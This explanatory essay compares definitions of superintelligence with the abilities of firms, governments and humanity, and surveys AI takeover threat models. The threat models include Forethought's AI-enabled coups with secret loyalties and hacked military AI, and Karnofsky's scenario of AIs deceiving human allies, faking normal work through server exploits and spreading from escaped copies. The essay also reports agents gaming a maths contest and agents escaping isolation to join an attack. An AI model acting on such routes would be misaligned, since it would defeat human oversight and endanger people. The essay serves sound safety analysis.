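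Genewein and colleagues also considered a definition they call "human obsolescence", under which a system is an ASI once it performs as well alone as it does with a large group of humans helping. An advantage of this definition is that it needs no cutoff date for the humans' tools, because the group always has the best one available, the AI itself. They rejected it because it sets a higher bar, perhaps much higher if people can still add something to powerful AI long after it has overtaken them. The name could also mislead, because even if people could add no cognitive work, they would still be needed to direct the AI towards results they find worthwhile. The definition would be even less suitable as a threshold for raising an alarm, since an AI that can ruin a country with the help of a few people is alarming whether or not it needs them.

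Google DeepMind places an AI that performs at expert level across a broad set of tasks, but no higher, between AGI and ASI. The company describes this level as arguably a form of superintelligence but doesn't name it. Aguirre's full AGI and the AI Futures Project's TED-AI are at about this level.

| System | What it must match or beat |
|---|---|
| AGI | The median human on most cognitive tasks |
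| Expert-level system (unnamed) | Human experts across a broad set of tasks |
| ASI | Tens of thousands of coordinated experts working for ten years with 2010 technology, in a tenth of the time |
| ASI by "human obsolescence" (rejected) | Itself with a large group of humans helping |
| Universal AI (AIXI) | Every possible agent, on average over all computable tasks; nobody can build it |

Genewein and colleagues concede that the ASI test, as written, would be a completely impractical benchmark. At an assumed salary of $200,000 a year, 20,000 experts would cost $40 billion for a single task, and nobody could make them forget what the world has learned since 2010. Genewein and colleagues add that people might not recognise an ASI if they gave it only mundane work.

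Past discoveries and open problems in mathematics offer partial substitutes. Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, suggested in 2025 giving an AI the information Einstein had in the early 1900s and seeing whether it comes up with general relativity. He thought the AI of the time clearly could not. When an AI proves something in mathematics that specialists have tried and failed to prove, it has outdone a real research field at least once. Genewein and colleagues mention several such results from 2026, including a proof about the equations of fluid flow that OpenAI has announced. But each result covers only one problem, and few problems have received anything like 200,000 years of expert attention.

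### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

How far this bar lies above the best individual depends on how capable large organisations are. Bostrom's book describes three forms of superintelligence that help in thinking about this. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects, and improves when it gains members or organises them better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot, much as people can do things that other animals cannot. *Superintelligence 5* compares the three forms to baking a cake faster, baking more cakes and baking better cakes.

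Two definitions of superintelligence use a typical person as the baseline for speed. *Speed superintelligence*, Pablo's entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's encyclopedia, describes a typical human mind sped up, which would produce centuries of ordinary thought in a short time but no unusual talent. *Quality superintelligence*, by Pablo and Leo, describes a mind at least as fast as a typical person's and qualitatively much more intelligent.

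Companies come closest to what Bostrom calls collective superintelligence, although he reserves that name for systems far beyond any present group. AISafety.info, a website that explains AI risk to newcomers, says that no number of people could write an operating system in one minute or play great chess at one second per move. It adds that ten thousand average physicists working together probably would not have invented general relativity, as Einstein did. Nobody can test that claim, but such a discovery seems to depend mostly on seeing the problem differently, and it is hard to see how a group could divide that work.

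Bostrom estimates that computer components run about ten million times faster than neurons and communicate about two million times faster. A fast enough mind can also replace much of a group, as in the comparison with the ten champions. *Superintelligence 5* suggests that a group's variety of knowledge and approaches is an exception, but partly withdraws this because one fast mind could try different approaches at different times.

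Bostrom also separates what each form of superintelligence can do directly from what it can do eventually. A collective superintelligence could design a speed or quality superintelligence, so all three could eventually do the same things. The 2010 date and ten-year limit in Google DeepMind's definition exclude this long run, so the comparison counts only the work the human group can do itself, not the work of any successor it might build.

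### Aircraft design and Go

Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, a page in an online encyclopedia about AI alignment, argues that a company's advantage over its best employee depends almost entirely on whether the work can be split up. Boeing can design a far better passenger aircraft than any one of its engineers because thousands of people can work on the wings, engines and wiring at the same time. Playing Go is hard to split up this way, so a company the size of Microsoft, entering a match in 2010, would probably not have played much better than its strongest player and would still have lost to the world champion.

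Size helps little when the best method is to pick the best person. For a rough estimate, suppose that everyone had trained at Go and that ability followed a bell curve. The best of 1,000 random employees would be about 3.1 standard deviations above average, the best of 100,000 about 4.3, and the best of the world's eight billion people about 6.3. Hiring a hundred times as many people would improve a company's best Go player by little more than one standard deviation, while a hundred times as many engineers would let it attempt an aircraft that it could not have attempted before.

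Arbital's other example is the chess game Kasparov versus the World. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played over the internet against a crowd that chose its moves by vote, and won. The game fits Arbital's claim that many players do not add up to one much stronger player, but it is weak evidence of how well a group can play. Voting is a crude way to combine opinions, and a small team of grandmasters who analysed each position together might have done better than the crowd. The game also doesn't show how much better the crowd played than its average member. Genewein and colleagues would in any case let the human side recruit Kasparov.

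Arbital adds that a company has no basic speed advantage over its staff, because speed does not add up across people. Its boldest claim, and the most important for danger, is that companies usually have worse strategy than their smartest employee, and often worse than their chief executive, because setting a company's overall direction is more like Go than like aircraft design. It offers little data for this. A commenter on the AI Impacts page gives some indirect support, noting that a company's share price often jumps when it dismisses its chief executive or abandons a mistake that many outsiders had recognised for years. Investors who see the mistake can bet against the company but cannot make it change course.

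A company's size may still help it more in choosing a strategy than in choosing a Go move. The chief executive may make the choice alone, but thousands of people supply the market research, legal advice and reports from dozens of countries that inform it. A brilliant employee without that information would often choose badly.

Experiments on small groups show a mixed pattern. AI Impacts lists several, and groups beat individuals in most of them:

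- In a 1932 study by Shaw, teams of four solved reasoning puzzles much more often than individuals did. On the hardest puzzles, which nobody solved, most of the suggestions that a team rejected were wrong, and usually someone other than the proposer had rejected them. Catching one another's errors seems to be a large part of the benefit.
- Thorndike (1938) found that groups did better at solving crosswords but not at making them.
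- Taylor and Faust (1952) had people play a version of twenty questions. Groups won, but groups of four did no better than pairs.
- When Gordon (1924) had people estimate an object's weight, the average of a group's guesses beat individual guesses, and larger groups did better.

None of these groups resembled a company with ten thousand employees, so the results are better evidence of why teams help than of how far the benefit extends to larger groups.

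Averaging many people's guesses of a weight works because their errors partly cancel. If each guess is typically wrong by 10 kilograms and the errors are independent, the average of *n* guesses is typically wrong by 10/√*n*, which is 1 kilogram for a hundred people. If any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the typical error of the average is 10 × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*). With ρ at 0.5, that is at least 7 kilograms, however many people guess. Copies of a single AI model learned from the same data and probably make similar mistakes, so averaging the answers of a thousand copies may help much less than averaging those of a thousand different people. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether a group of near-identical copies can get the benefits that human groups get from diversity.

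### Whether better organisation would change this

A commenter on the AISafety.info article objects that organising people's work is different from having them work side by side. The commenter sees no reason why a clever enough organisation of human-level minds could not emulate a greater mind, with more depth and perhaps even more speed. History gives the idea some support. *SRG 4*, another commentary on Bostrom's book, lists writing, printing, currency and new forms of business organisation among the changes that made organisations smarter. An experiment by Woolley and colleagues (2010), also on AI Impacts' list, gives it some support too. Groups that did well at one kind of task tended to do well at others, and this depended more on how well members coordinated than on their average or highest intelligence.

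The remaining room for improvement is much less clear. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* counted significant advances in science and technology from four lists and estimated that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The number of scientists probably grew by about as much, so total output hardly changed. The commenter blamed organisation, because scientists can read only so many papers and most discoveries go unnoticed. On this view, solving these problems would bring enormous gains.

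Others in the discussion thought that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries. A physicist said that many laboratories could do the first experiments on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, but that a publishable experiment some years later required stacking several flawless layers and destroying the surface beneath them. The organisational explanation also seems to imply that science would keep its present pace if it shrank to its size in the 1700s, which the physicist doubted. The commenter had not put the data online, and the counts fit both explanations.

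This matters for Google DeepMind's definition because it specifies a "well-coordinated" human group. If bad organisation holds science back a thousandfold, a well-coordinated field would be far more capable than any real one, and the bar for ASI would be much higher than "beats a research field" suggests. If hard problems hold it back instead, the bar is close to what existing fields achieve. Genewein and colleagues do not specify how good the coordination should be.

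The commenter's hope for speed is harder to defend. Messages between people take time, so staff cannot confer during a one-second chess move, however they are organised. An organisation can only think beforehand. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of the retailer Target, where an employee can react to a shoplifter as fast as anyone, but the company worked out its procedures months earlier. A chess team could likewise memorise replies to thousands of positions, but would lose the benefit as soon as its opponent played something new.

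AI groups may escape some of these limits. Genewein and colleagues say that human organisations need many layers of management because people exchange information slowly, whereas an AI chief executive could almost literally talk to every employee. Arbital expects a superintelligence to run perfectly cooperative copies of itself. Evidence from current systems is more mixed. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 case study by Paglieri and colleagues in which AI agents had to prove mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug that let it swap a hard problem for a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly. Other agents then denounced the cheating, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott.

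### Where a firm is a much higher bar

The distance between "beats the best person" and "beats a firm" therefore varies enormously from task to task.

| Task | What a large group adds to the best person | Distance between the two bars |
|---|---|---|
| Designing an airliner; auditing thousands of companies | Nearly everything, since no one could finish alone | Very large |
| Estimating a quantity; checking a long proof for errors | Independent guesses and fresh eyes | Moderate |
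| Choosing a company's strategy | Information, but perhaps little judgement | Small for the decision, large for carrying it out |
| Playing Go or chess with ample time | Some shared analysis | Small |
| Playing chess at one second per move | Preparation only | Almost none |
| Inventing a theory such as general relativity | Probably little, though nobody has tested it | Probably small |

An AI also gains most from running more copies on the tasks at the top of the table. Copies help less on the tasks lower down, but there the firm is hardly stronger than its best member, so an AI that beats the best person nearly matches the firm. An AI that already matches the best human at everything could therefore come close to Google DeepMind's ASI without getting any smarter, if its owner had enough computing power and could make the copies work together. Genewein and colleagues make a similar argument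 from a lower starting point, finding it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level instances, each running orders of magnitude faster than a person, would amount to ASI. How much computing power this would take depends on how much efficiency is lost by splitting up work and on how fast compute grows, which they put at roughly tenfold a year, including better algorithms.

This argument is weakest in the middle of the table. If copies of one model share the same blind spots, a million of them may be hardly better than ten at checking a proof, whereas people in a research field have learned different things from different teachers. Specialised copies might solve this, but Genewein and colleagues observe that specialisation among AI agents is currently often superficial and that groups gain mostly from working in parallel.

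### From ability to danger

Genewein and colleagues define ASI by ability alone. Their definition leaves out the system's goals, what it controls and who opposes it, all of which affect whether people should fear it. Existing companies, for example, already outperform every individual at a great many tasks, yet none has come close to killing everyone.

Companies do less harm partly because people run them. Arbital points out that even tobacco companies, which have behaved psychopathically towards the public, consist of people who would object to a plan that killed them too. Executives also answer personally to courts and public opinion. If a company had a rival's chief executive murdered, it would keep most of the gains, while the people who arranged the murder would bear most of the legal risk. An ASI made only of software would lack these internal restraints unless its developers built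 in something similar.

A warning about ASI therefore needs a claim about aims. Genewein and colleagues refer to instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives a system reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off, because both help it achieve that goal. They expect pressure to give AI more autonomy, since human feedback is slow and expensive. A system that is corrected less relies more on whatever objectives it has learned. They note that even an AI that only answers questions and has no goals of its own might not be safe, because a system trained to make accurate predictions could benefit from steering its users towards questions with predictable answers. Bad aims can also come from the owner, and an obedient ASI would make a malicious government or company far more dangerous.

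The warning also needs an explanation of how the system would get the money, access or equipment to act on the world. Neither Google DeepMind's definition nor Ngo's notation includes one. The forecasts by Genewein and colleagues exclude legal restrictions and the equipment through which AI affects physical things.

Finally, companies face opposition from equally large competitors, larger alliances, governments and trading partners, all staffed by people who think at the same speed. Arbital argues that a fast enough AI could escape this balance. If the leading AI project is two months ahead of the next and its system thinks a hundred times faster than people do (an invented figure), the lead amounts to nearly 17 years of thinking. The system might use that time to invent things or plan tactics that no human has thought of. But if several ASIs of similar ability belonged to different owners,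 each would face opponents as capable as itself, and it would again be apt to compare an ASI to a firm among other firms.

With these additions, the danger claim is specifically about an AI that outperforms a research field, pursues aims that the rest of humanity cannot correct, has ways of acting in the world and meets no opponent of similar ability. But an AI can do serious harm without outperforming a research field. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (METR, August 2026) found that about 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another but coordinated through an unauthorised message board. They were nowhere near beating a corporation at virtually all tasks.

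A commenter on the AI Impacts page thinks one human's ability is probably not enough for an AI to improve itself, and that it would have to match at least a large scientific institute. If so, a bar at the level of a research field would mark the start of runaway progress as well as the point at which an AI can outthink organisations. The AI Futures Project's milestones for automated research partly fit this view, since they require an AI to replace a whole research staff, though only in AI research.

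## A national government, or all of humanity, as the measure

A government gets more done than any one of its officials for much the same reason that a firm gets more done than any one of its employees. A government also commands soldiers, collects taxes and decides what is legal. Anyone who defines dangerous AI by comparison with a government therefore has to decide whether the AI must match only the government's thinking or also its power.

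### A country of geniuses in a data centre

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, specifies the level of AI that makes him worry about civilisation as a whole. He calls it "powerful AI" and sums it up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He describes one extremely able worker and then supposes that there are many of them.

| Element | Amodei's specification |
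|---|---|
| Level of each copy | Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, such as biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing |
| Means of acting | Everything a person has who works at a computer, including internet access; no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment remotely |
| Independence | Carries out tasks that take hours, days or weeks, and asks for clarification as a good employee would |
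| Number | Millions of copies, running on the computers that trained the model |
| Speed | Roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, except where the physical world or other software is slower |
| Teamwork | Copies work separately or together, perhaps with some groups trained for particular jobs |

This definition compares each copy of the AI with one person. Its standard of "most relevant fields" is also looser than the standard for Aguirre's full AGI, which must match top experts at essentially every cognitive task. Amodei brings in the government through a thought experiment. He imagines that 50 million people, all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman or technologist, appear somewhere in the world in about 2027 and take ten cognitive actions for every one that anyone else takes. He then asks what the national security adviser of a major state should think.

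The adviser would want to know whether the newcomers were hostile and could dominate the world militarily. If they instead followed instructions, terrorists might use them as mercenaries, or a dictator or company might own them. Even if the country were peaceful, it could cause mass unemployment, and the pace of change might destabilise other countries. Amodei thinks a competent official would probably call this the most serious national security threat in a century, possibly ever. He thinks the country would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to.

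Fifty million people at ten times human speed do as much thinking as 500 million at normal speed. The definition itself allows anything from the equivalent of 10 million people (a million copies at ten times human speed) to 500 million (five million copies at a hundred times). The adviser would be alarmed at either end, but the fiftyfold difference matters a great deal when estimating the computing power the threshold implies.

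This argument relies partly on the word "country". A real country has territory and an army, and no one can switch it off, whereas geniuses in a data centre would at first depend on someone else's electricity and live under someone else's laws. Amodei admits that the analogy is imperfect, but his reservation is about the geniuses' motives, which could range from complete obedience to alien aims.

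He regards the geniuses' lack of bodies as the best argument that they could not take over. He answers that they could seize existing machines such as self-driving cars, speed up research on robots, or build their own fleet. He also doubts that control requires physical presence, because people already do a great deal on behalf of others they have never met. He spends more effort on whether the AI would want to take over. He rejects both the view that this could not happen and the view that training inevitably produces power-seeking, and concludes that the risk is real because AI systems have proved unpredictable.

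A tester could check the individual level by, for instance, giving one copy an unsolved theorem. The national level is much harder to test, because nobody can safely pit millions of copies against a government. The result would also depend on the opponent. Amodei expects defences against such an AI to work only if the defender has a comparably powerful one, so the same data centre could overwhelm a state without such an AI but only rival a state that has one.

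### Strategically superhuman agents

The term "strategically superhuman agents" is meant to name the ability that would make such a country dangerous, which is beating the best human groups at real-world strategy. *Not all capabilities will be created equal* proposed the term on the discussion forum LessWrong in early 2025. According to the post, strategic ability today usually involves predicting the world accurately across some broad domain, especially what people and groups will do. It also involves social skills, including persuasion, manipulation, delegation and building coalitions, as well as planning and acquiring resources over years and adjusting smoothly when circumstances change.

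The post's central claim is that existential risks from AI will come no sooner than agents with *human*-level strategic ability, and probably soon after. The danger may therefore start before an agent can beat the best groups. From then on, the post argues, humanity is safe only if every such agent has goals compatible with human interests, or if people model its capabilities ever more accurately and enforce limits on them. Humanity loses on the day somebody creates an agent that meets neither condition, even if nothing visible happens, because people will then be "more like pawns than players".

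This threshold concerns strategic ability, as distinct from the runaway research that worries those who use the best AI researcher as their measure. An AI that improved itself very quickly would have little chance to deal with people while it learned, so it might become a brilliant researcher but a poor politician. The post's author considers this possible in principle but not plausible, and is most afraid of projects to build artificial chief executives, generals and presidents.

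One commenter pointed out that the bar rises if AI advisers make the best human groups more capable, so an agent might never beat them however powerful it became. The author accepted a moving bar because human strategic ability changes anyway, as it did with the invention of crowdfunding. The commenter then suggested using AI advisers to keep human groups permanently ahead. The author thought this possible in principle but did not rely on it, because an AI could usually adopt whatever made people stronger, except for things like brain implants and genetic enhancement of children.

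A moving bar suits the purpose better than Google DeepMind's fixed 2010 date because an agent's opponents would use current tools. The author's reason for pessimism is weaker because it depends on the agent being able to get the same tools, and a government might keep its best AI advisers on computers that no outside agent can reach.

In reply to the commenter with the penniless agent on his laptop, the author added the more extreme case of an AI sealed inside a perfect simulation, which has no strategic power however clever it is. The commenter still suspected an assumption that an AI with good strategy would quickly dominate everyone. He thought that even the most strategically capable groups are not very powerful without large resources, and that the first such agents would have only a limited advantage because people would be using plenty of other AI.

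In the discussion of *Superintelligence 6*, another commentary on Bostrom's book, a reader raised a different objection to the claim that danger comes "no sooner" than human-level strategy. The reader argued that an AI might need to excel in only one critical field, such as warfare or financial trading, provided it could also foil attempts to stop it. The reader's example was a trading program that arranges its investments so that switching it off would ruin many powerful institutions. The program would not need to build coalitions or practice statesmanship. But the reader allowed that people might build in this protection from the start, and in that case they would have supplied much of the strategy.

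### A tournament between models and managers

Hardly anyone has measured strategic ability directly. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) tested one part of it, predicting the success of business ventures. The test used 30 American technology projects on Kickstarter, where members of the public pay in advance for proposed products. The projects had all launched after the AI models' training data ended and were still raising money, so no model could have memorised the results.

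About 20 language models read anonymous 500-word summaries of the projects, two at a time, and chose the one that would raise more. Each model compared every pair of the 30 projects twice, once in each order, for a total of 870 comparisons, and its ranking ordered the projects by number of wins. The researchers also recruited 346 managers online, who each judged three pairs, and pooled their answers into one ranking. Three investors with business-school training ranked all 30 projects alone, on paper and on camera, without search engines or AI. The researchers deposited the predictions online before they knew the outcomes.

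They scored each ranking by its rank correlation with the real one, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no better than chance. The formula is ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is how many places a project's predicted rank is from its actual rank and *n* is the number of projects. Solving it for the root mean square of *d*, with *n* = 30 and ignoring ties, gives the typical size of a miss.

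| Forecaster | Rank correlation | Typical miss, in places | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (best model) | 0.74 | 6 | 79% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 9 | 67% |
| 346 managers, pooled | 0.19 | 11 | 56% |
| Worst investor | 0.04 | 12 | about 52% |
| Guessing | 0 | 12 | 50% |

Pooled human judgement fell well short of the best model at ranking. Adding the best investor's ranking to the best model's lowered the score to 0.67. Combining the two best models gave 0.77, an improvement over the best model alone too small to distinguish from luck.

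The lead over the managers is well supported (*p* = 0.001). The lead over the best investor is less certain, because its *p*-value (0.063) is above the usual 0.05 threshold and picking the best of some 20 models after seeing the results tends to overstate the winner's performance. When the researchers repeated the test on 26 other projects with only the models, the correlations were somewhat lower and the models' ranking was only moderately similar.

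The managers' pool was also thin, with 1,038 judgements spread over 870 comparisons. Most comparisons therefore rested on one person's opinion, and errors had little chance to cancel out. The managers did better at spotting big winners. The five projects they ranked highest raised 85% as much money as the actual top five, compared with 50% for the best investor's choices and about 19% for random ones. Several models scored in the same range as the managers.

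The tournament tests very little statecraft. It covers predicting how a crowd of customers will behave, which is a small part of the first skill listed for a strategically superhuman agent. Unlike a rival government, the customers weren't trying to prove the forecasters wrong, and the results were known within weeks. Nobody had to persuade anyone, give orders or rescue a plan after two bad years. Csaszar and colleagues mention competitors' reactions, the difficulty of carrying out a decision and longer time horizons as matters for later tests. The human side also included no team that discussed the projects together, so even as a test of forecasting, the tournament doesn't measure how well the best human groups would do.

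### Humanity as a whole

The highest bars compare AI with all of humanity. One is Ngo's usual picture of superintelligence, a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI. Another comes from Bostrom's book. *Superintelligence 6* summarises a figure in the book that shows machine intelligence rising through four levels. It first matches a representative adult with the information and tools available in a developed country. It then reaches "crossover", where the AI does most of the work of improving itself further. Next, a single system becomes as capable as all of human civilisation, and finally it reaches strong superintelligence.

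Bostrom fixes the human and civilisation levels as they were in 2014, which gives this bar the same weakness as Google DeepMind's 2010 date. Crossover comes before the civilisation level, so the AI would be driving most of its own improvement well before it could match everybody. A reader in the discussion of *Superintelligence 6* thought the book's argument for this was too weak, because new projects attract interest and effort all the time and none has grown to rival the rest of the world in producing what it needs. The reader wanted figures for how much effort would grow and where crossover lies, since one of the two must be unusual for a single project to take over the world.

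The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers want governments to halt the development of superintelligence, has published two significantly different definitions of artificial superintelligence (ASI). *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) defines it as AI that can "substantially surpass humanity in all strategically relevant activities", such as economic, scientific and military ones. Six months later, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defined it as AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks".

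The earlier wording compares AI with humanity and concerns what it can do in the world, so an AI that writes bad poetry could qualify. The later wording excludes that AI but could include a system locked in a room. "Humans" might also mean individuals, which would bring the standard closer to the one in Yudkowsky and Soares's book than to Bostrom's comparison with civilisation. The choice of wording affects policy less than one might expect, because the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose is meant to stop progress well short of either threshold, before AI can automate AI research, even though superintelligence is what they fear most.

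Comparing an AI with all of humanity is also difficult because humanity does not act as a unit, so the term "decisive strategic advantage" may describe the danger better. Barnett and Scher define it as a strategic position from which one actor could achieve world domination and no other could effectively challenge it. The actor might be a government that owns an AI, or the AI itself.

The strength an actor needs for domination can be far from what it needs to outperform everyone. Suppose, for illustration, that the two strongest states have strengths of 30 and 25 and all the others together have 45, although real power does not add up so neatly. An actor with a strength of 35 could defeat any single state but would lose to the two strongest together, and defeating all of them at once would take more than 100. The strength required for domination therefore ranges from just over 30 to just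 over 100, depending on which states join forces. How much of that strength the AI must supply depends on who uses it. The strongest state already has 30 and needs only a modest contribution from its AI to overpower any one rival, while an AI that begins with nothing must supply the whole amount.

Yoshua Bengio applies similar reasoning to democracy in *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security* (2024). He argues that modern democracy developed when no single person could easily defeat a majority of others who could communicate and coordinate. The first superintelligence could change that, because whoever controlled it would have better scientific, psychological and planning abilities than any other organisation. In the invented sum, an AI could raise its owner's strength or stop the others from joining forces. Spreading distrust among a hundred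 allies may well be easier than defeating them by force, and it would not require an AI that surpasses humanity in all strategically relevant activities.

### Overthrowing a state without outperforming it

Some people set a much lower bar for a takeover because they mean control of only one country. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) examines how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize a state, including an established democracy. The AI in this analysis surpasses top human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power, such as weapons development, controlling military systems, strategic planning, public administration, persuasion and hacking. An AI could meet this standard and still be useless at medicine or teaching.

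Such an AI raises the risk of a coup in three ways. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials, who sometimes refuse orders, with AI systems loyal to them alone. The head of an AI company could train systems with a secret loyalty, which those systems could pass on to the AI systems they design. Or a few people could keep the most powerful AI abilities to themselves. Forethought also describes four routes by which military AI could bring down a government. These routes place very different requirements on the AI.

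| Route | What the plotters need beforehand | What the AI must do |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed command structure | An army of autonomous weapons that obey one person | Replace soldiers and follow orders |
| Secret loyalty | An army that has bought weapons with a hidden master | Pass the army's tests, then obey the hidden master |
| Hacking | Autonomous weapons in wide use, many with the same flaws | Find the flaws and disable or capture many weapons at once |
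| Secret build-up | Exclusive access to AI that excels at military research, and factories or a chance to build them | Design and manufacture a new force before anyone notices |

On the first route, a robot that fights about as well as a soldier and never disobeys would be enough, even if it couldn't outthink anyone, because the plotter already has the authority to command it. Only the last route comes close to pitting the AI's abilities against the state's.

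Coups have never required outperforming a state. Between 1950 and 2010, soldiers or other members of the elite carried out more than 200 successful ones. Forethought notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough when the plotters could keep the rest of the army from intervening. If three of an army's 100 battalions join a plot, five resist and 92 wait to see who wins, the plotters have to deal with only five. They may not have to fight at all if they can persuade those five that the outcome is already settled. Many coups have succeeded by appearing inevitable, and an AI that controlled military communications or advised most officers could create that appearance. In one of Forethought's scenarios, plotters hack the army's AI adviser so that it tells everyone at once that the coup has broad support.

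Outperforming a government and being able to overthrow it are separate thresholds, and an AI could meet either without the other. A government forecasts the weather, pays pensions, inspects meat, negotiates treaties and does thousands of other things, and an AI that outperformed it would have to do nearly all of them better. That would not give the AI control of any soldiers. Overthrowing the government requires control of a few critical points and the obedience or passivity of everyone else. Coups are rare in stable democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions, however well the government performs, and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

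Holding a country against the will of its population may require an AI that can do most of a state's work, even if seizing the country did not. New rulers normally need the cooperation of workers and officials, who can strike or resign. If AI could do their jobs, strikes would lose much of their force and a small group could govern alone.

Even when the bar for skill is low, the amount of AI needed can be large. Forethought expects that by 2030 companies could run millions or billions of copies, if each copy used computing power as efficiently as a human brain. Together, these copies could put more labour into military research than the whole world does today. The secret build-up depends on numbers like these, but an executive coup by a head of state, helped by good legal advice and clever propaganda, could need far fewer copies.

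Some of Forethought's recommendations therefore limit who controls AI rather than how capable it is. It wants a rule that no single person may direct enough military AI to stage a coup. It also wants armies to use AI from several companies to develop their systems, so that a single hidden loyalty cannot compromise all of those systems. A regulator could check compliance with the first rule by examining the chain of command, without measuring how intelligent the AI is.

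### Intelligence and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, known for the essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), argue that power depends on resources and access as well as on intelligence. This objection applies to every definition that measures AI against a state or humanity. AI Impacts' *Framing AI strategy* lists things that states can do, such as enforcing regulations, expropriating property, nationalising companies, funding research on the scale of the Apollo programme and building up military forces. Intelligence helps with each of these, but a state can expropriate a factory mainly because its courts and police will act on the order. If intelligence were the main limit on power, one would also expect exceptionally clever people to run most countries and companies, and it is far from obvious that they do.

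Amodei accepts part of the point when he ranks AI companies last among those who might misuse AI to seize power. They have the data centres, the models and the expertise, and some are in daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people. But they lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state, so much of what they would have to do would be illegal or at least highly suspicious.

Bostrom's own argument also needs more than intelligence. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a reconstruction of the book's central argument, includes the separate premise that a superintelligence has "the cognitive and physical means" to take control of any resources on earth. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection challenges the "physical" part of that premise.

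One reply is that humanity dominates the earth because of its brains rather than its muscles or teeth, as Bostrom (2009) argues in *Superintelligence*, a short essay that shares its title with his later book. Brains produced social organisation, technology and wealth, so on this view intelligence turns into resources over time. But the history also supports the other side, since this took thousands of years and an enormous number of people, and a clever person alone in a forest has very little power.

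A better reply is that people will give AI the access themselves. Forethought expects military competition to push governments into deploying autonomous weapons, perhaps in haste during a crisis, and companies already have commercial reasons to connect AI to their systems. People will give resources to an AI they find useful enough, so it won't have to defeat anyone to get them. This reply doesn't show that intelligence amounts to power, and much of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument still stands, because the danger depends on decisions that governments and companies can still refuse to make.

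The objection is strongest for nuclear weapons, because a state that has them can threaten a devastating response however clever its attacker is. Amodei is not confident that this would deter a country of geniuses. They might find ways to locate and strike nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches. They might also take over a country through surveillance and propaganda alone, with no clear moment when a nuclear response would seem appropriate. He concedes that none of this may be feasible, but thinks the stakes are too high to count on that.

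## Counting copies of a human-level AI: Karnofsky's argument

Many copies of an AI might together rival a state. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the foundation Open Philanthropy, argued this in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes. Even if each AI could do only what a capable person can do from a computer, its developer could run enough copies to rival humanity in population and resources. If the copies attacked together, Karnofsky thinks they could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He says his argument does not need the better-known fear of a superintelligence that outwits everybody and invents new weapons. He leaves the question of why the AIs would attack for later posts.

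### Several hundred million copies

Karnofsky takes his inputs from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which uses the human brain to estimate how much compute a transformative AI would need. He assumes that the first human-level AI appears around 2036 and needs 10³⁰ FLOP to train and 10¹⁴ FLOP/s to run.

10³⁰ FLOP ÷ 10¹⁴ FLOP/s = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years

The compute used to train the AI could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year each. That is over a thousand times the staff of Google or Intel, over a hundred times the active and reserve forces of the United States, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. Copies can also work around the clock, while a full-time employee works about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so the copies would do the work of well over a billion employees. If training took three months, the same chips could afterwards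 run about 1.2 billion copies at once for as long as their owner kept them on.

Karnofsky treats this number as a starting point, because the copies could earn money to rent more hardware and look for ways to run more copies on the same hardware. He says the number would be larger still under Cotra's central estimates, which put human-level AI later.

The count is so high because training takes far more computing than running. Villalobos and Atkinson estimate that the compute used to train a model of any size could generate about three times as many tokens as the model learned from. A model that learned from 10¹³ tokens could write 3 × 10¹³ with that compute, as many as about 95,000 copies would write in a year at ten tokens a second. If developers enlarge the model and its data in equal proportion, a training run of 10³⁰ FLOP supports about 39 million such copies, roughly an eighth of Karnofsky's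 figure. *Counting AGIs*, a 2024 survey of such calculations, quotes an estimate that 300,000 copies of GPT-4 could run in parallel at ten words a second, and that three million copies of GPT-5 could run on the chips that trained it.

### What the copies would need besides numbers

Karnofsky accepts that people could make life harder for hostile AIs by switching off the servers, and thinks the AIs would need at least one "AI headquarters", property where they could safely run servers, do research and build military equipment. They might get it by recruiting human allies through deception, threats or sincere promises of good treatment later. The allies could rent servers and buy land in their own names, so the site would look like any other business. The AIs might instead use security holes in their own company's servers to fake normal work while they did something else. They could pay for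 all this by trading on financial markets or selling inventions.

Once the headquarters had enough weapons and allies, governments would hesitate to attack it, as they do with many small countries. Karnofsky expects the AIs to behave well until then, because rebels usually wait for a real chance of winning instead of making isolated attacks.

Karnofsky thinks keeping the number of AIs low would not remove the danger. If most of the world's computers ran no human-level AI, a single escaped copy could hack or rent some of them, make a few more copies and grow from there. He describes this with a phrase from the researcher Carl Shulman, "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks."

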